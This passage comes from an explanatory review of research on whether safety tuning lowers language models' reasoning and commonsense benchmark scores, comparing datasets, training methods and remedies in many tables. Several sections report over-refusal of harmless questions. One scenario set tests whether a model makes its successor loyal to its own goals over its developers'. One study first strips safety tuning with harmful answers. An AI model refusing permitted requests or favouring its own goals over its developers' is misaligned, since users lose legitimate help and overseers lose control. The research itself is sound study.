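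| Parameters | Safe responses | Reasoning average | MMLU-Pro alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35.8 → 90.3 | 44.2 → 43.0 | 34.5 → 33.2 |
| 7 billion | 45.4 → 93.3 | 60.4 → 57.4 | 49.3 → 49.8 |
| 8 billion | 55.7 → 94.6 | 56.3 → 55.2 | 49.2 → 49.5 |
| 14 billion | 64.5 → 95.6 | 70.2 → 68.8 | 65.5 → 65.9 |
| 32 billion | 68.4 → 96.1 | 74.8 → 76.1 | 70.0 → 71.2 |

After tuning, the share of safe responses rose by 40 points on average, and the average reasoning score fell by 1.1 points. About three-fifths of that drop comes from AIME 2024, where the five models together solved five fewer problems out of 150. MMLU-Pro is the only one of the five tests large enough to measure a change of about a point in a single model, since its 12,102 questions give each score a standard error of roughly 0.4 points. Four of the five models scored slightly higher on it after tuning. The evidence for any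 general loss is therefore weak.

On the smaller tests, some scores rose and others fell. On HumanEval, the 14-billion-parameter model lost 5.5 points and the 32-billion-parameter model gained 7.4. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so these changes amount to 9 and 12 answers and are weak evidence of an effect. The 32-billion-parameter model's higher average is similarly weak evidence that safety tuning improves reasoning.

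Wang and colleagues noticed that the safety-tuned models had begun to refuse harmless questions that merely sound dangerous. On a test of such questions, two of the models answered an average of 68.9%. Adding as many as 915 harmless requests to the training data raised this to 78.1% but lowered the share of safe responses from 94.0% to 90.3%. The reasoning average rose slightly, from 56.3% to 57.2%. A safety score that counts only responses to harmful requests doesn't measure refusals of harmless ones, so a model that refused everything would get full marks.

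### The same data with different results

Wang and colleagues also trained their two smallest models on SafeChain, which provides a check on the Safety Tax results. With 1,000 examples, the 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning average rose from 60.4% to 60.6%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's fell from 44.2% to 41.3%. With all 40,000 examples, the averages were 59.7% and 40.0%. Compared with 1,000 examples, the full dataset lowered each model's reasoning average by only about one point and made the models 3.5 and 5.2 points safer.

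The two models also differ in how STAR-1 compares with SafeChain. On the 7-billion-parameter model, STAR-1 produced more than twice SafeChain's safety gain and a larger reasoning loss, as a trade-off between safety and reasoning would predict. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, STAR-1 again produced the larger safety gain but the smaller reasoning loss.

The two teams' experiments are most comparable on the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which both tuned on 1,000 examples for five epochs. In Huang and colleagues' tests, its GPQA score fell from 55.6% to 40.4% with DirectRefusal and to 54.5% with SafeChain. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it rose from 56.6% to 61.6% with STAR-1. That gain is ten questions and could be chance, but a loss as large as DirectRefusal's would have been obvious. STAR-1 also raised the share of safe responses from 68.4% to 96.1%, so this is good evidence that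 making a model safer doesn't have to weaken its reasoning.

The comparison doesn't prove that STAR-1's examples are better, because the two teams used different learning rates. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step. Huang and colleagues set it to 0.00005, five times Wang and colleagues' default of 0.00001. A higher rate can make the model learn the refusals faster and also overwrite more of what it already knew. Training the same model separately on each of the three sets, at both learning rates, would show how much of the difference comes from the examples and how much from the learning rate.

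### Fifty examples, or thirty

Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, added safety examples to the reasoning training instead of tuning the model afterwards. They retrained a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 from its Qwen starting point on the original 1,000 reasoning examples plus safety examples chosen at random from STAR-1. As few as 50 safety examples cut the rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, from 80.2% to 4.9%. For a Llama model trained the same way, the rate fell from 81.7% to 8.1%.

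Yong and Bach tested the Qwen-based model on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond and saw no loss of reasoning ability. They show those scores only in a chart, so a loss of a point or two is hard to rule out. Their setup also differs slightly from the Safety Tax experiment. Both of their models received reasoning training from the same starting point, one with safety examples and one without, so neither had to retain the skills from that training through a later round of tuning.

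Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, used even fewer prompts on a finished model, VibeThinker-3B. They had it answer 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts, rather than showing it written refusals, and a judge model scored its answers for safety and helpfulness. The training favoured weight changes that raised these scores, while keeping the weights close to their starting values. Unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%. The model solved 185 of 200 mathematics problems, one fewer than before.

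They also tried group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, with 1,000 prompts. This time the rate of unsafe responses barely changed, from 15.4% to 15.2%, while the model solved ten fewer problems. The loss could be chance, but like LIMO's result with SafeChain, it shows that a reasoning score can fall without safety improving. Huang and colleagues tested only SFT and left open whether their findings would hold for reinforcement learning. These two runs don't settle that, because there was only one per method and they used different prompts.

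The table compares the main experiments. Each team used its own safety tests, so the rates of unsafe answers can be compared before and after tuning but not between teams.

| Safety data | Model | Training | Unsafe answers | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 short refusals (DirectRefusal) | s1.1-32B | SFT, learning rate 0.00005 | 60.4 → 0.8 | 63.4 → 32.5 (three tests) |
| 1,000 with long reasoning (SafeChain) | s1.1-32B | SFT, learning rate 0.00005 | 60.4 → 30.8 | 63.4 → 56.3 (three tests) |
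| 1,000 with long reasoning (SafeChain) | DeepSeek distilled, 7 billion | SFT | 54.6 → 32.9 | 60.4 → 60.6 (five tests) |
| 1,000 with policy reasoning (STAR-1) | DeepSeek distilled, 7 billion | SFT, learning rate 0.00001 | 54.6 → 6.7 | 60.4 → 57.4 (five tests) |
| 1,000 with policy reasoning (STAR-1) | DeepSeek distilled, 32 billion | SFT, learning rate 0.00001 | 31.6 → 3.9 | 74.8 → 76.1 (five tests) |
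| 50 from STAR-1 | s1.1-7B | mixed into reasoning training | 80.2 → 4.9 | no loss seen (two tests) |
| 30 prompts | VibeThinker-3B | judged answers, weights held near the start | 15.4 → 9.9 | 93.0 → 92.5 (one test) |
| 1,000 prompts | VibeThinker-3B | GRPO | 15.4 → 15.2 | 93.0 → 88.0 (one test) |

The number of examples explains little of the difference in reasoning loss, since the largest loss and the only clear gain in reasoning both came with sets of 1,000. The size of the safety gain doesn't explain it either. STAR-1 reduced unsafe answers to a few per cent, not far from DirectRefusal's result, with a small fraction of the reasoning loss.

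### Safety tuning and commonsense scores

The experiments on reasoning models used mathematics, science and programming tests. The most direct evidence on commonsense comes from much smaller models that answer without a long chain of thought. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) tuned four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and tested them on HellaSwag and WinoGrande.

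They first removed the models' existing safety tuning by training them on about 15,600 harmful questions with harmful answers. Then they tuned the models for safety in five to eight stages. In each stage, a program wrote new prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The model gave several answers to each prompt, and other models scored them for safety and helpfulness. The researchers turned the scored answers into about 1,000 preference pairs and trained the model on them with a variant of DPO that put 99% of the weight on safety.

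| Model | HellaSwag: original | safety removed | after tuning | WinoGrande: original | safety removed | after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 53.7 | 56.3 | 60.0 | 69.5 | 69.9 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 43.4 | 44.7 | 46.6 | 58.8 | 60.3 | 60.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 45.2 | 46.6 | 48.9 | 59.5 | 60.5 | 63.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 50.8 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 62.8 | 64.3 | 63.7 |

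Safety tuning raised all four models' HellaSwag scores by 1.9 to 3.8 points compared with versions that had the tuning removed. Gains of this size are unlikely to be due to chance on a test of 10,042 questions. On WinoGrande, two models gained 2.7 and 4.2 points with the tuning, while the other two answered one and eight fewer of the 1,267 questions correctly.

However, removing the safety tuning had also raised every model's HellaSwag score, by up to 2.6 points. Since training a model to give harmful answers and training it to avoid them both raised the score, the later gain is unlikely to come from the safety content. It more likely comes from something both rounds of training shared, such as further practice at writing fluent answers.

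Saha and colleagues also tuned the models on a fixed set of about 70,000 human-labelled preference pairs. HellaSwag scores changed by at most 0.4 points and WinoGrande scores by at most 0.6, but human raters judged three of the four models clearly safer. The Llama model's safety rating rose from 2.77 to 3.80 out of 5, slightly more than with the staged method, while its HellaSwag score rose by 0.1 points. The ratings cover only 30 prompts per model, but they are reasonable evidence that a small model can become safer with almost no change in its commonsense scores.

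The staged method lowered all four models' scores by 0.8 to 5.1 points on Lambada, the word-prediction test on which Askell and colleagues had seen slight losses in 2021. These losses conflict with the HellaSwag results, which alone would suggest that safety tuning improved the models' grasp of language.

### Adding safety examples during pretraining

Developers can also try to influence a model's behaviour before any tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* compares four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For one of them, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which AI systems act responsibly when a lot is at stake.

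The researchers tested the models on 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal either to its developers' goals or to its own. The added synthetic documents lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on scenarios they covered. The rate also fell from 40% to 6% on scenarios they didn't cover, so the model hadn't simply memorised the right choices. Random guessing would produce 50%, so the ordinary model was not far from guessing. The difference persisted after all the models had gone through the same SFT and DPO. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rate was then 34% for the ordinary model and 9% for the model trained on the added documents.

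The loss was at most 4 points on average over seven common capability benchmarks. That is more than STAR-1's average loss and less than SafeChain's loss on s1.1-32B, but the comparison is rough. The Safety Tax and STAR-1 figures come from a single model before and after tuning, whereas this one comes from separately trained models, which can differ slightly for reasons unrelated to the added documents. Each training run took about 20,000 hours of processor time, so repeating it to measure that variation would be expensive. Safety is also measured differently here, by whether the model chooses the responsible action in a described scenario rather than whether it refuses a harmful request.

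### What developers' own comparisons can show

A developer could measure the safety tax directly by training a model twice, with and without its safety examples, and publishing both sets of scores. The developer comparisons covered so far don't isolate safety training. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4 before and after RLHF measured the combined effect of all that tuning, and Anthropic's 2022 experiments trained models to be helpful and harmless at the same time.

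DeepSeek-R1 raises the same difficulty. Huang and colleagues quote its technical report, which describes a last stage of reinforcement learning meant to make the model more helpful and harmless and to refine its reasoning. OpenAI has also used a method it calls deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about written safety policies before answering. Wang and colleagues say it balances safety and reasoning better than earlier methods but depends on data that OpenAI hasn't released.

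Olmo 3 is better suited to measuring the effect of safety training because its data and intermediate versions are public. Latif and colleagues measured how often the 7-billion-parameter versions gave unsafe answers to one set of harmful requests. The rate fell from 39.0% for the base model to 3.0% after the Instruct version's SFT, and was 3.9% at the end of its training. But *Alignment Pretraining* reports that only 150,000 of the roughly 2.15 million conversations in the SFT data are safety examples. The other two million teach the model to follow instructions, chat and solve science problems, which can also change its reasoning scores. Outside researchers could isolate the safety tax by repeating the SFT without the safety examples and comparing the two models on the same tests.

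## Why would tuning change a score, and can a loss be prevented?

Alignment tuning may lower a reasoning score by overwriting weights that the model needs for other tasks, by training on answers too unlike the model's own, or by rewarding the wrong kind of answer. Researchers have designed remedies based on each explanation, and most of the evidence comes from tests of those remedies. A successful remedy supports an explanation only if it could not have protected the score in some other way.

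### Which preference pairs cause forgetting?

Forgetting happens when later training changes weights that an earlier skill depended on. In DPO, the effect of each preference pair on the weights follows from the loss given earlier, −log σ(β × margin), where the margin starts at zero. The gradient lists how the loss would change with a small increase in each weight, and training moves the weights a small step the opposite way. For one pair, the gradient is

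∇loss = −β × σ(−β × margin) × (∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected))

The last bracket sets the direction of the step, which makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The factor σ(−β × margin) weights the pair. It starts at 0.5 for every pair and, with β = 0.1, falls to 0.12 when the margin reaches 20, so a pair has less effect once the model has learned it.

*Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, the source of the worked example of an alignment tax near the start, uses this gradient to argue that some pairs do more damage than others. Its method, BALIGN, gives each pair a risk score based on three properties:

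- **Reference margin.** This is the chosen answer's mean log-probability per token minus the rejected answer's, both measured before tuning. If it is large and positive, the model already prefers the chosen answer and has little to learn. If it is large and negative, training has to work against a strong preference.
- **Length difference.** This is the number of tokens in the chosen answer minus the number in the rejected one.
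- **Vocabulary.** This is how closely the words of the prompt and chosen answer match those of general benchmarks, with rarer words counting more.

The case against large length differences is mathematical. Let *a* be the average change in log-probability per token of the chosen answer since training began, and *b* the same for the rejected answer. Then

margin = (*a* + *b*)/2 × length difference + (*a* − *b*) × mean length

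Suppose the chosen answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100. If training raises the log-probability of every token in both answers by 0.01, the margin grows by 0.01 × (300 − 100) = 2. The loss falls, although the model has learned nothing about which answer is better.

The argument about reference margins is less rigorous. The reference margin doesn't appear in the factor that weights each pair, and DPO only requires the model to move towards the chosen answer, not to end up preferring it. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether these pairs do more harm.

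For each property, the researchers ranked the pairs in a human preference dataset and divided them into five equal groups. They trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each group and measured the alignment tax on the same five benchmarks as in the worked example. The gain is the increase in the share of unseen pairs for which the model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. The tax and the gain are both in percentage points.

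| Group | Margin: tax | gain | Length: tax | gain | Vocabulary: tax | gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 0.08 | 3.33 | 0.38 | 3.20 | 0.95 | 3.80 |
| Second | 0.37 | 3.46 | 0.82 | 2.95 | 1.43 | 3.93 |
| Third | 0.52 | 4.02 | 1.77 | 2.26 | 0.73 | 3.42 |
| Fourth | 0.84 | 3.33 | 1.35 | 3.20 | 0.84 | 2.61 |
| Highest risk | 3.48 | 1.75 | 2.19 | 3.12 | 0.85 | 1.67 |

The pairs with the most extreme reference margins caused by far the largest score loss and taught the model little about preferences. Length differences had a weaker effect. Vocabulary didn't predict forgetting, but pairs that resembled the benchmarks produced smaller alignment gains.

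The researchers controlled which pairs each model saw, so this is better evidence than a correlation, but the groups could still differ in other ways. For example, the group with extreme margins may contain many short answers, because an average over a few tokens varies more than one over hundreds. The researchers also didn't measure how far the weights moved, so the experiment doesn't confirm that larger weight changes caused the losses.

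BALIGN combines the three risk scores and keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest total. These are the results for harmlessness preferences:

| Training data | Llama 3.1: tax | Llama 3.1: gain | Qwen 2.5: tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5.42 | 8.67 | 1.49 |
| Random 5% | 1.08 | 7.00 | 0.70 |
| 5% chosen by BALIGN | 0.93 | 10.82 | 0.13 |

Training on a random 5% of the data removed 80% of Llama's loss, so most of the benefit came from using less data. BALIGN improved the average by a further 0.15 points, about as much as one extra correct answer on HumanEval would. Its advantage in alignment gain is clearer. However, the researchers chose BALIGN's settings for each model using held-out data that included questions from the same benchmarks, whereas random selection has no settings to adjust.

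### Averaging the weights before and after RLHF

If weight changes cause the loss, moving the weights partway back should restore some of the lost skill. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested this on OpenLLaMA-3B in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They first gave the model supervised training on conversations. Then they repeatedly had it write several answers to each prompt, used a reward model to pick the best, and trained OpenLLaMA on the selected answers. As the reward rose, scores on reading comprehension and translation kept falling.

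The researchers then averaged each weight before RLHF, θ₀, with the same weight afterwards, θ₁:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

The averaged model is the model before RLHF when α = 0 and the model after RLHF when α = 1. Plotting benchmark scores against reward for the values in between gives a curve that shows how much skill the model retains at each level of reward. Other methods also produce such curves, such as stopping training at different points or varying a penalty on weight changes. Averaging retained more skill at the same reward than nearly all of these methods.

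It also did better on two of three benchmarks than mixing in pretraining text, even when the mix had four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. OpenAI used a different proportion when it mixed pretraining text into RLHF, so this comparison didn't test OpenAI's exact method.

Averaging helped some layers more than others. When Lin and colleagues averaged only the first eight of the 26 layers, both the reward and the benchmark scores improved. They suggest that early layers represent basic features of words, useful for every task. They therefore developed a version with a separate α for the early, middle and late layers, and tried it on two 7-billion-parameter Zephyr models that other developers had tuned with DPO. The win rate is the share of comparisons with GPT-4's answers that the model won, as judged by GPT-4.

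| Model | Win rate | Reading comprehension | Commonsense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.1 → 9.3 | 37.5 → 38.9 | 66.3 → 66.6 | 36.6 → 37.2 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 → 11.5 | 41.2 → 42.5 | 66.3 → 66.4 | 38.1 → 38.7 |

The commonsense scores, which combine AI2 ARC, PIQA and a set of school reading questions, hardly changed. The table doesn't include scores from before DPO, so it's unclear whether there was any commonsense loss to recover.

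These experiments show that the weight changes affect scores, but not whether they damaged a skill or only changed how the model expresses it. Averaging also brings back some of the earlier style of answering, which could affect the score on DROP, one of the two reading tests, because its scoring penalises longer answers.

### Removing the conflicting part of an update

Averaging undoes part of every change, harmful or not. Gradient projection tries to remove only the part that interferes with other skills, and does so before each training step. If *g* is the gradient from the safety examples and the columns of *U* are the directions to protect, the training uses

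*g*′ = *g* − *UU*ᵀ*g*

The columns of *U* have length one and are at right angles to each other. *U*ᵀ*g* measures how far *g* points along each protected direction, and multiplying by *U* turns these amounts into a vector to subtract. For example, suppose a model has only two weights, the gradient is *g* = (3, 4) and the protected direction is (1, 0). Then *U*ᵀ*g* = 3 and the part to subtract is (3, 0), which leaves *g*′ = (0, 4), so the step changes only the second weight.

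Sun and colleagues take the protected directions from the model's gradients on a few hundred general examples, some about helpfulness and some about truthfulness. A small enough step at right angles to these gradients barely changes the loss on those examples. The gradients shift as the model learns, so the method recalculates them every few steps.

The researchers trained two Instruct models on 10,000 safety examples, first with SFT and then with DPO. They compared projection with weight averaging, which provided an independent test of weight averaging. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

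| Model | Version | StrongREJECT (safety) | MMLU | IFEval | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | before safety tuning | 56.6 | 71.1 | 67.3 | 1.9 |
| | after | 99.9 | 69.0 | 43.3 | 0.3 |
| | after, weights averaged | 83.3 | 70.2 | 62.1 | 1.0 |
| | after, with projection | 94.5 | 70.0 | 57.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | before safety tuning | 44.8 | 73.5 | 64.3 | 3.3 |
| | after | 95.5 | 72.1 | 51.9 | 0.5 |
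| | after, weights averaged | 73.4 | 72.9 | 60.4 | 1.6 |
| | after, with projection | 97.1 | 70.6 | 64.0 | 3.0 |

Both remedies restored much of the models' ability to follow instructions, as measured by IFEval, but averaging reduced safety far more than projection did. On MMLU, projection raised Llama's score by one point and lowered Qwen's by 1.5, so these results show little sign of an effect on academic knowledge or reasoning.

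Sun and colleagues' main result is that projection raised Llama's "average gain" from 19.7% to 33.0%. This figure averages the relative changes on ten benchmarks, including the safety tests. The improvement comes mainly from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, where Llama's accuracy was three points higher with projection than without it. Those three points are 158% of the starting score of 1.9%, so they add 15.8 points to the ten-benchmark average, more than the whole improvement of 13.2 points. Sun and colleagues advise reading the average together with the individual scores.

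The more persuasive evidence comes from changing which directions were protected. In DPO on Qwen, protecting only helpfulness left the SimpleQA score at 1.9%, while protecting only truthfulness raised it to 3.2%. If projection worked only by weakening the training, the choice of direction shouldn't matter so much.

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect the model's internal calculations instead. They run 1,000 general examples through the model and record the inputs that reach each weight matrix *W*. If *K* contains these inputs and the update Δ satisfies Δ*K* = 0, then

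(*W* + Δ)*K* = *WK*

The layer therefore produces the same output as before for those inputs. In the two-weight example, an update of (0, 4) doesn't change the output for the input (1, 0), because 0 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 0. In practice, the method allows updates in directions that the general examples use very little, so the protection is approximate.

Niu and colleagues presented the method at the ICLR conference in 2026. They used it in reinforcement learning on about 11,000 safety prompts. The table compares the method with DPO on safety labels from the full dataset.

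| Model | Version | Harmful answers (HarmBench) | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | before | 7.5 | 75.4 | 27.6 |
| | DPO | 5.7 | 62.6 | 22.9 |
| | projection | 0.2 | 76.4 | 27.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | before | 13.8 | 81.7 | 74.8 |
| | DPO | 18.3 | 80.7 | 74.3 |
| | projection | 0.5 | 82.0 | 75.1 |

Projection preserved Llama's math scores. There was little loss to prevent in Qwen, since even DPO lowered its scores by only about a point. Some of the protected examples came from the same source as GSM8K, so the method partly protected that score by design, and the stable MATH scores are more informative.

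DPO and reinforcement learning differ in many ways, so it is fairer to compare three versions of GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Niu and colleagues started from. GRPO alone made the models safe but lowered their general scores. Adding the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model protected those scores but left the models much less safe. Replacing the penalty with projection made the models safe and preserved most of their general ability.

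In a two-dimensional t-SNE plot, the weights appeared to move further with projection than in either of the other versions. If so, the direction of a change matters more than its size. However, t-SNE doesn't preserve distances reliably, so the scores are stronger evidence.

### Training answers in the model's own words

Another explanation is that safety examples teach a model to write in an unfamiliar way, which disrupts its reasoning on other problems. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, had the reasoning model s1.1-7B rewrite each safety example in its own words before training on it. They kept the original example when the rewrite exceeded 5,000 tokens or commented on the instructions.

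They tried this on DirectRefusal, which has one-sentence reasoning, STAR-1, which has policy-based reasoning, and R1-ACT, which has reasoning in a fixed three-step structure. Before safety tuning, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and responded safely to 38.3% of harmful requests.

| Safety data | Reasoning: original | rewritten | Safe responses: original | rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
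| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting the examples recovered about three-quarters of the loss from DirectRefusal but only a fifth of the loss from STAR-1. It also helped the larger s1.1-32B. That model's reasoning average fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original DirectRefusal examples, but only to 60.1% with the rewritten ones.

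In a further experiment, Xie and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 600 DirectRefusal examples and varied how many of them were rewritten. Accuracy rose with the share rewritten, from 29.0% with none to 66.4% with all, and the model's answers to mathematics problems became more like those of the untuned model. This is good evidence that rewriting protects the score, but weaker evidence that familiar wording is the reason, because rewriting a one-sentence refusal can also make it longer and more varied.

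Some of the reasoning scores look unreliable. Xie and colleagues report 19.2% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but Niu and colleagues report 74.8% for the same model on MATH, the dataset MATH-500 is drawn from. One evaluation probably missed many correct answers. Xie and colleagues also stopped each solution at 5,000 tokens, so a change in how a model formats or finishes its answers could affect the scores.

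Xie and colleagues used the higher of the two learning rates, and their model lost 17 points after training on STAR-1. Wang and colleagues had used a rate one-fifth as high, and a different model with 7 billion parameters lost only 3 points. The models and tests differ, but this suggests that the learning rate explains part of the earlier disagreement between the STAR-1 and Safety Tax results.

### Do short refusals teach a model to stop thinking early?

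Training on DirectRefusal's one-sentence reasoning may have taught models to shorten their reasoning on mathematics problems. Consistent with this, the loss was larger with DirectRefusal than with STAR-1, whose examples contain longer reasoning.

The loss from R1-ACT fits this explanation less well. Its examples reason in three steps, including assessing whether the request is harmful, yet training on them lowered the reasoning average almost as much as DirectRefusal did. Refusals of harmless questions don't explain the similarity, because the model refused far fewer of them after R1-ACT training. It answered 81.2% of questions that only sound dangerous, compared with 49.8% after DirectRefusal. Perhaps any short, fixed pattern of reasoning interferes with long solutions, but R1-ACT's examples differ from the other sets in too many ways to show this.

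Refusals may also spread to unrelated questions. Xie and colleagues found phrases such as "I should not answer this question" in replies to harmless requests. They think this also explains why the tuned models' mathematics answers shared so few words with the original model's.

Like Huang and colleagues, they don't report how long the mathematics solutions were. A more direct test would prevent the tuned model from ending its reasoning until it had written as much as the original model. If the score recovered, the model could still do the mathematics and had only learned to stop too soon.

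### Rewards for safe reasoning

Reinforcement learning avoids fixed training answers, because the model learns from text it has written itself. In Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), *SAVeR²*, the reward for a response to a harmful prompt is the sum of four scores:

1. whether the reasoning recognises that the request is harmful
2. whether both the reasoning and the answer are free of harmful content
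3. whether the answer agrees with the reasoning
4. whether the answer offers safe and useful advice

Although these rewards are called "verifiable", GPT-4o assigns them using guidelines that another model writes for each prompt. This grading is more specific than a single safety rating, but less objective than checking a number against an answer key. The training also includes mathematics, programming and general questions, most of which have checkable answers.

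The method uses projection only when the goals conflict. If *g* is the safety gradient and *r* is the reasoning gradient, it calculates

*g*′ = *g* − min(0, *g* · *r*) / ‖*r*‖² × *r*

If *g* = (3, 4) and *r* = (1, 0), then *g* · *r* = 3. The product is positive, so a safety step also improves reasoning, and the formula leaves *g* unchanged. If *g* = (−3, 4), the product is −3, so a safety step harms reasoning, and the formula changes *g* to (0, 4). The projection described earlier would give (0, 4) in both cases, removing the helpful change as well as the harmful one.

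The researchers tested three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning average covers two mathematics tests, two programming tests and one knowledge test. The last column is for GRPO with a single reward for safe responses.

| Parameters | Safe on StrongREJECT | Reasoning: before | after SAVeR² | after plain GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 32.9 → 99.4 | 45.9 | 47.4 | 44.2 |
| 7 billion | 52.1 → 99.0 | 65.5 | 64.8 | 61.8 |
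| 14 billion | 76.7 → 100 | 73.4 | 73.8 | 72.5 |

The averages stayed close to where they began, but the models also practised reasoning problems, which could have offset a loss from safety training. Even so, the 7-billion-parameter model solved about ten fewer of the 166 problems on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, fell from 86.6% to 85.3% on the knowledge test, while its reasoning about harmful requests became much safer.

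Sun, Liu and colleagues also removed one component at a time from the 7-billion-parameter version. Without projection, it solved about 12 fewer of the 500 problems in MATH-500 and two fewer in LiveCodeBench. Without the reasoning problems, it solved 12 fewer in MATH-500 and six fewer in LiveCodeBench. Differences this small could be due to chance, so these tests don't establish how much either component contributed.

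### Why scores sometimes rise

The zero-shot and few-shot scores of Bai and colleagues' larger models suggest that some gains come from learning to handle the question format. Tuning can also teach a model to write out its steps. In the baker's problem, a model that answers at once has to multiply 6 by 12 and subtract 50 before it writes anything. If it writes "6 × 12 = 72" first, it can use the 72 and only has to subtract. Preference tuning may encourage this if people prefer answers with explanations.

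In Niu and colleagues' comparison, BFPO, an existing method that uses both safety and helpfulness data, raised GSM8K scores by 2.9 points for Llama and 2.2 for Qwen, but changed MATH scores by at most 0.6. The result fits these explanations, because a better layout or clearer steps might be enough for simple word problems but not for harder ones. Nobody checked the written solutions for such improvements, and each gain is only about twice the standard error of a single score.

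Under log-likelihood scoring, the model writes nothing, so written reasoning steps can't explain a gain. One possible explanation is that tuning changed which options the model assigns high probability.

Scores can also rise and then fall within the same training run, as commonsense scores did in the RLHF experiment by Lin and colleagues. The model may have quickly learned to answer questions and then gradually lost other abilities. Whether researchers report an alignment bonus or an alignment tax can therefore depend on when they stop training.

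### Which explanations have causal support?

The strongest causal evidence supports simple claims about training, but it doesn't show what happened inside the model. Tuning on a random sample of the preference data lowered scores much less than tuning on the full set. The random sample was only a baseline for BALIGN, so the researchers had no reason to make it look good. Mixing pretraining text into OpenAI's RLHF prevented the drop in HellaSwag scores.

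Two kinds of evidence support the explanation based on conflicting gradients. Changing the protected direction changed which scores were preserved, and an older projection method also worked when Sun and colleagues compared it with their own. The older method raised Qwen's IFEval score after SFT from 57.3% to 61.9%, but lowered safety by about four points. Sun and colleagues consider gradient conflict one of several causes, along with the choice of data, the training settings and the sensitivity of the benchmarks.

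The evidence for familiar wording comes from tests by the researchers who proposed the rewriting method, one of whom also led the Safety Tax experiment. The evidence for SAVeR²'s rewards also comes from its developers, who changed several things at once. No one has yet directly tested the idea that short refusals cut reasoning short.

*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reports an experiment on attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. Switching off the heads that mattered most for reasoning sharply reduced reasoning performance, but simple classifiers applied to the model's internal state could still detect the safety information almost as well as before. This suggests that safety behaviour doesn't depend on the same components as reasoning, which would make it possible in principle to train one without damaging the other.

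The experiment tested whether damaging reasoning affects safety, so it doesn't show that safety tuning leaves those components unchanged. *EvalSafetyGap* similarly warns that tracing refusals to particular parts of a network doesn't prove that tuning changed only the model's style or left its reasoning intact.

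## When does a changed score mean changed reasoning ability?

A benchmark score measures how a model performed under one set of test conditions, while the model's reasoning ability is the range of problems it can solve across all reasonable ways of asking. Tuning can change the score without changing the ability, for instance by making the model refuse questions it could answer. Few of the experiments described so far measured the two separately.

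A model's score can depend heavily on how a question is asked. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) followed one model through pretraining and tested the same facts in several formats. The model could complete a sentence with the facts after about 70,000 training steps and pick them from a list of options after 99,000, but it needed 868,000 steps to handle negated multiple-choice questions. A test at step 500,000 that used only negated questions would have suggested that the model didn't know the facts. The formats weren't just easier or harder ways to test the same knowledge, because only 32% of the facts tested in sentence completion had become retrievable in that format by the time predicted from the model's progress in other formats. Ability may therefore be partly tied to the type of task, which makes it risky to infer a general loss from one test.

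### Tests with and without the chat template

Leaving out the chat template, with its markers around each message, gives a tuned model unfamiliar input, and adding it does the same to a base model. Some invented scores show how much could depend on this:

| Model | Plain prompt | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 70% | 60% |
| Tuned | 64% | 70% |

Tuning appears to lower the score by six points with the plain prompt and raise it by ten with the template. When each model gets the format that suits it, the two score the same. Testing both models with both formats can show whether the format explains a change in score. It is best to choose each model's format on separate questions, because taking the higher of two noisy scores on the test itself inflates the result.

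The template doesn't always help a tuned model. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), adding it lowered the accuracy of all six models on a sample of 200 mathematics problems, usually substantially. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) measured how strongly Qwen 2.5 models favoured the better answer in a pair. The tuned version favoured it more than the base version at every size, both with and without the template. But the template made the preference much stronger in two of the tuned models, so only the direction of tuning's effect was safe to report.

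Even when the general format is right, a wrong detail can damage the results. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) points out that lm-eval's chat version of one popular test prevents Qwen 3 from reasoning inside the special markers it learned to use. According to *Ambient LLMs* (2026), Llama 3.1 writes degenerate text if the evaluator omits the token that opened every document in its training. Reading a few dozen raw answers would quickly expose a fault like this.

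### When option probabilities disagree with the written answer

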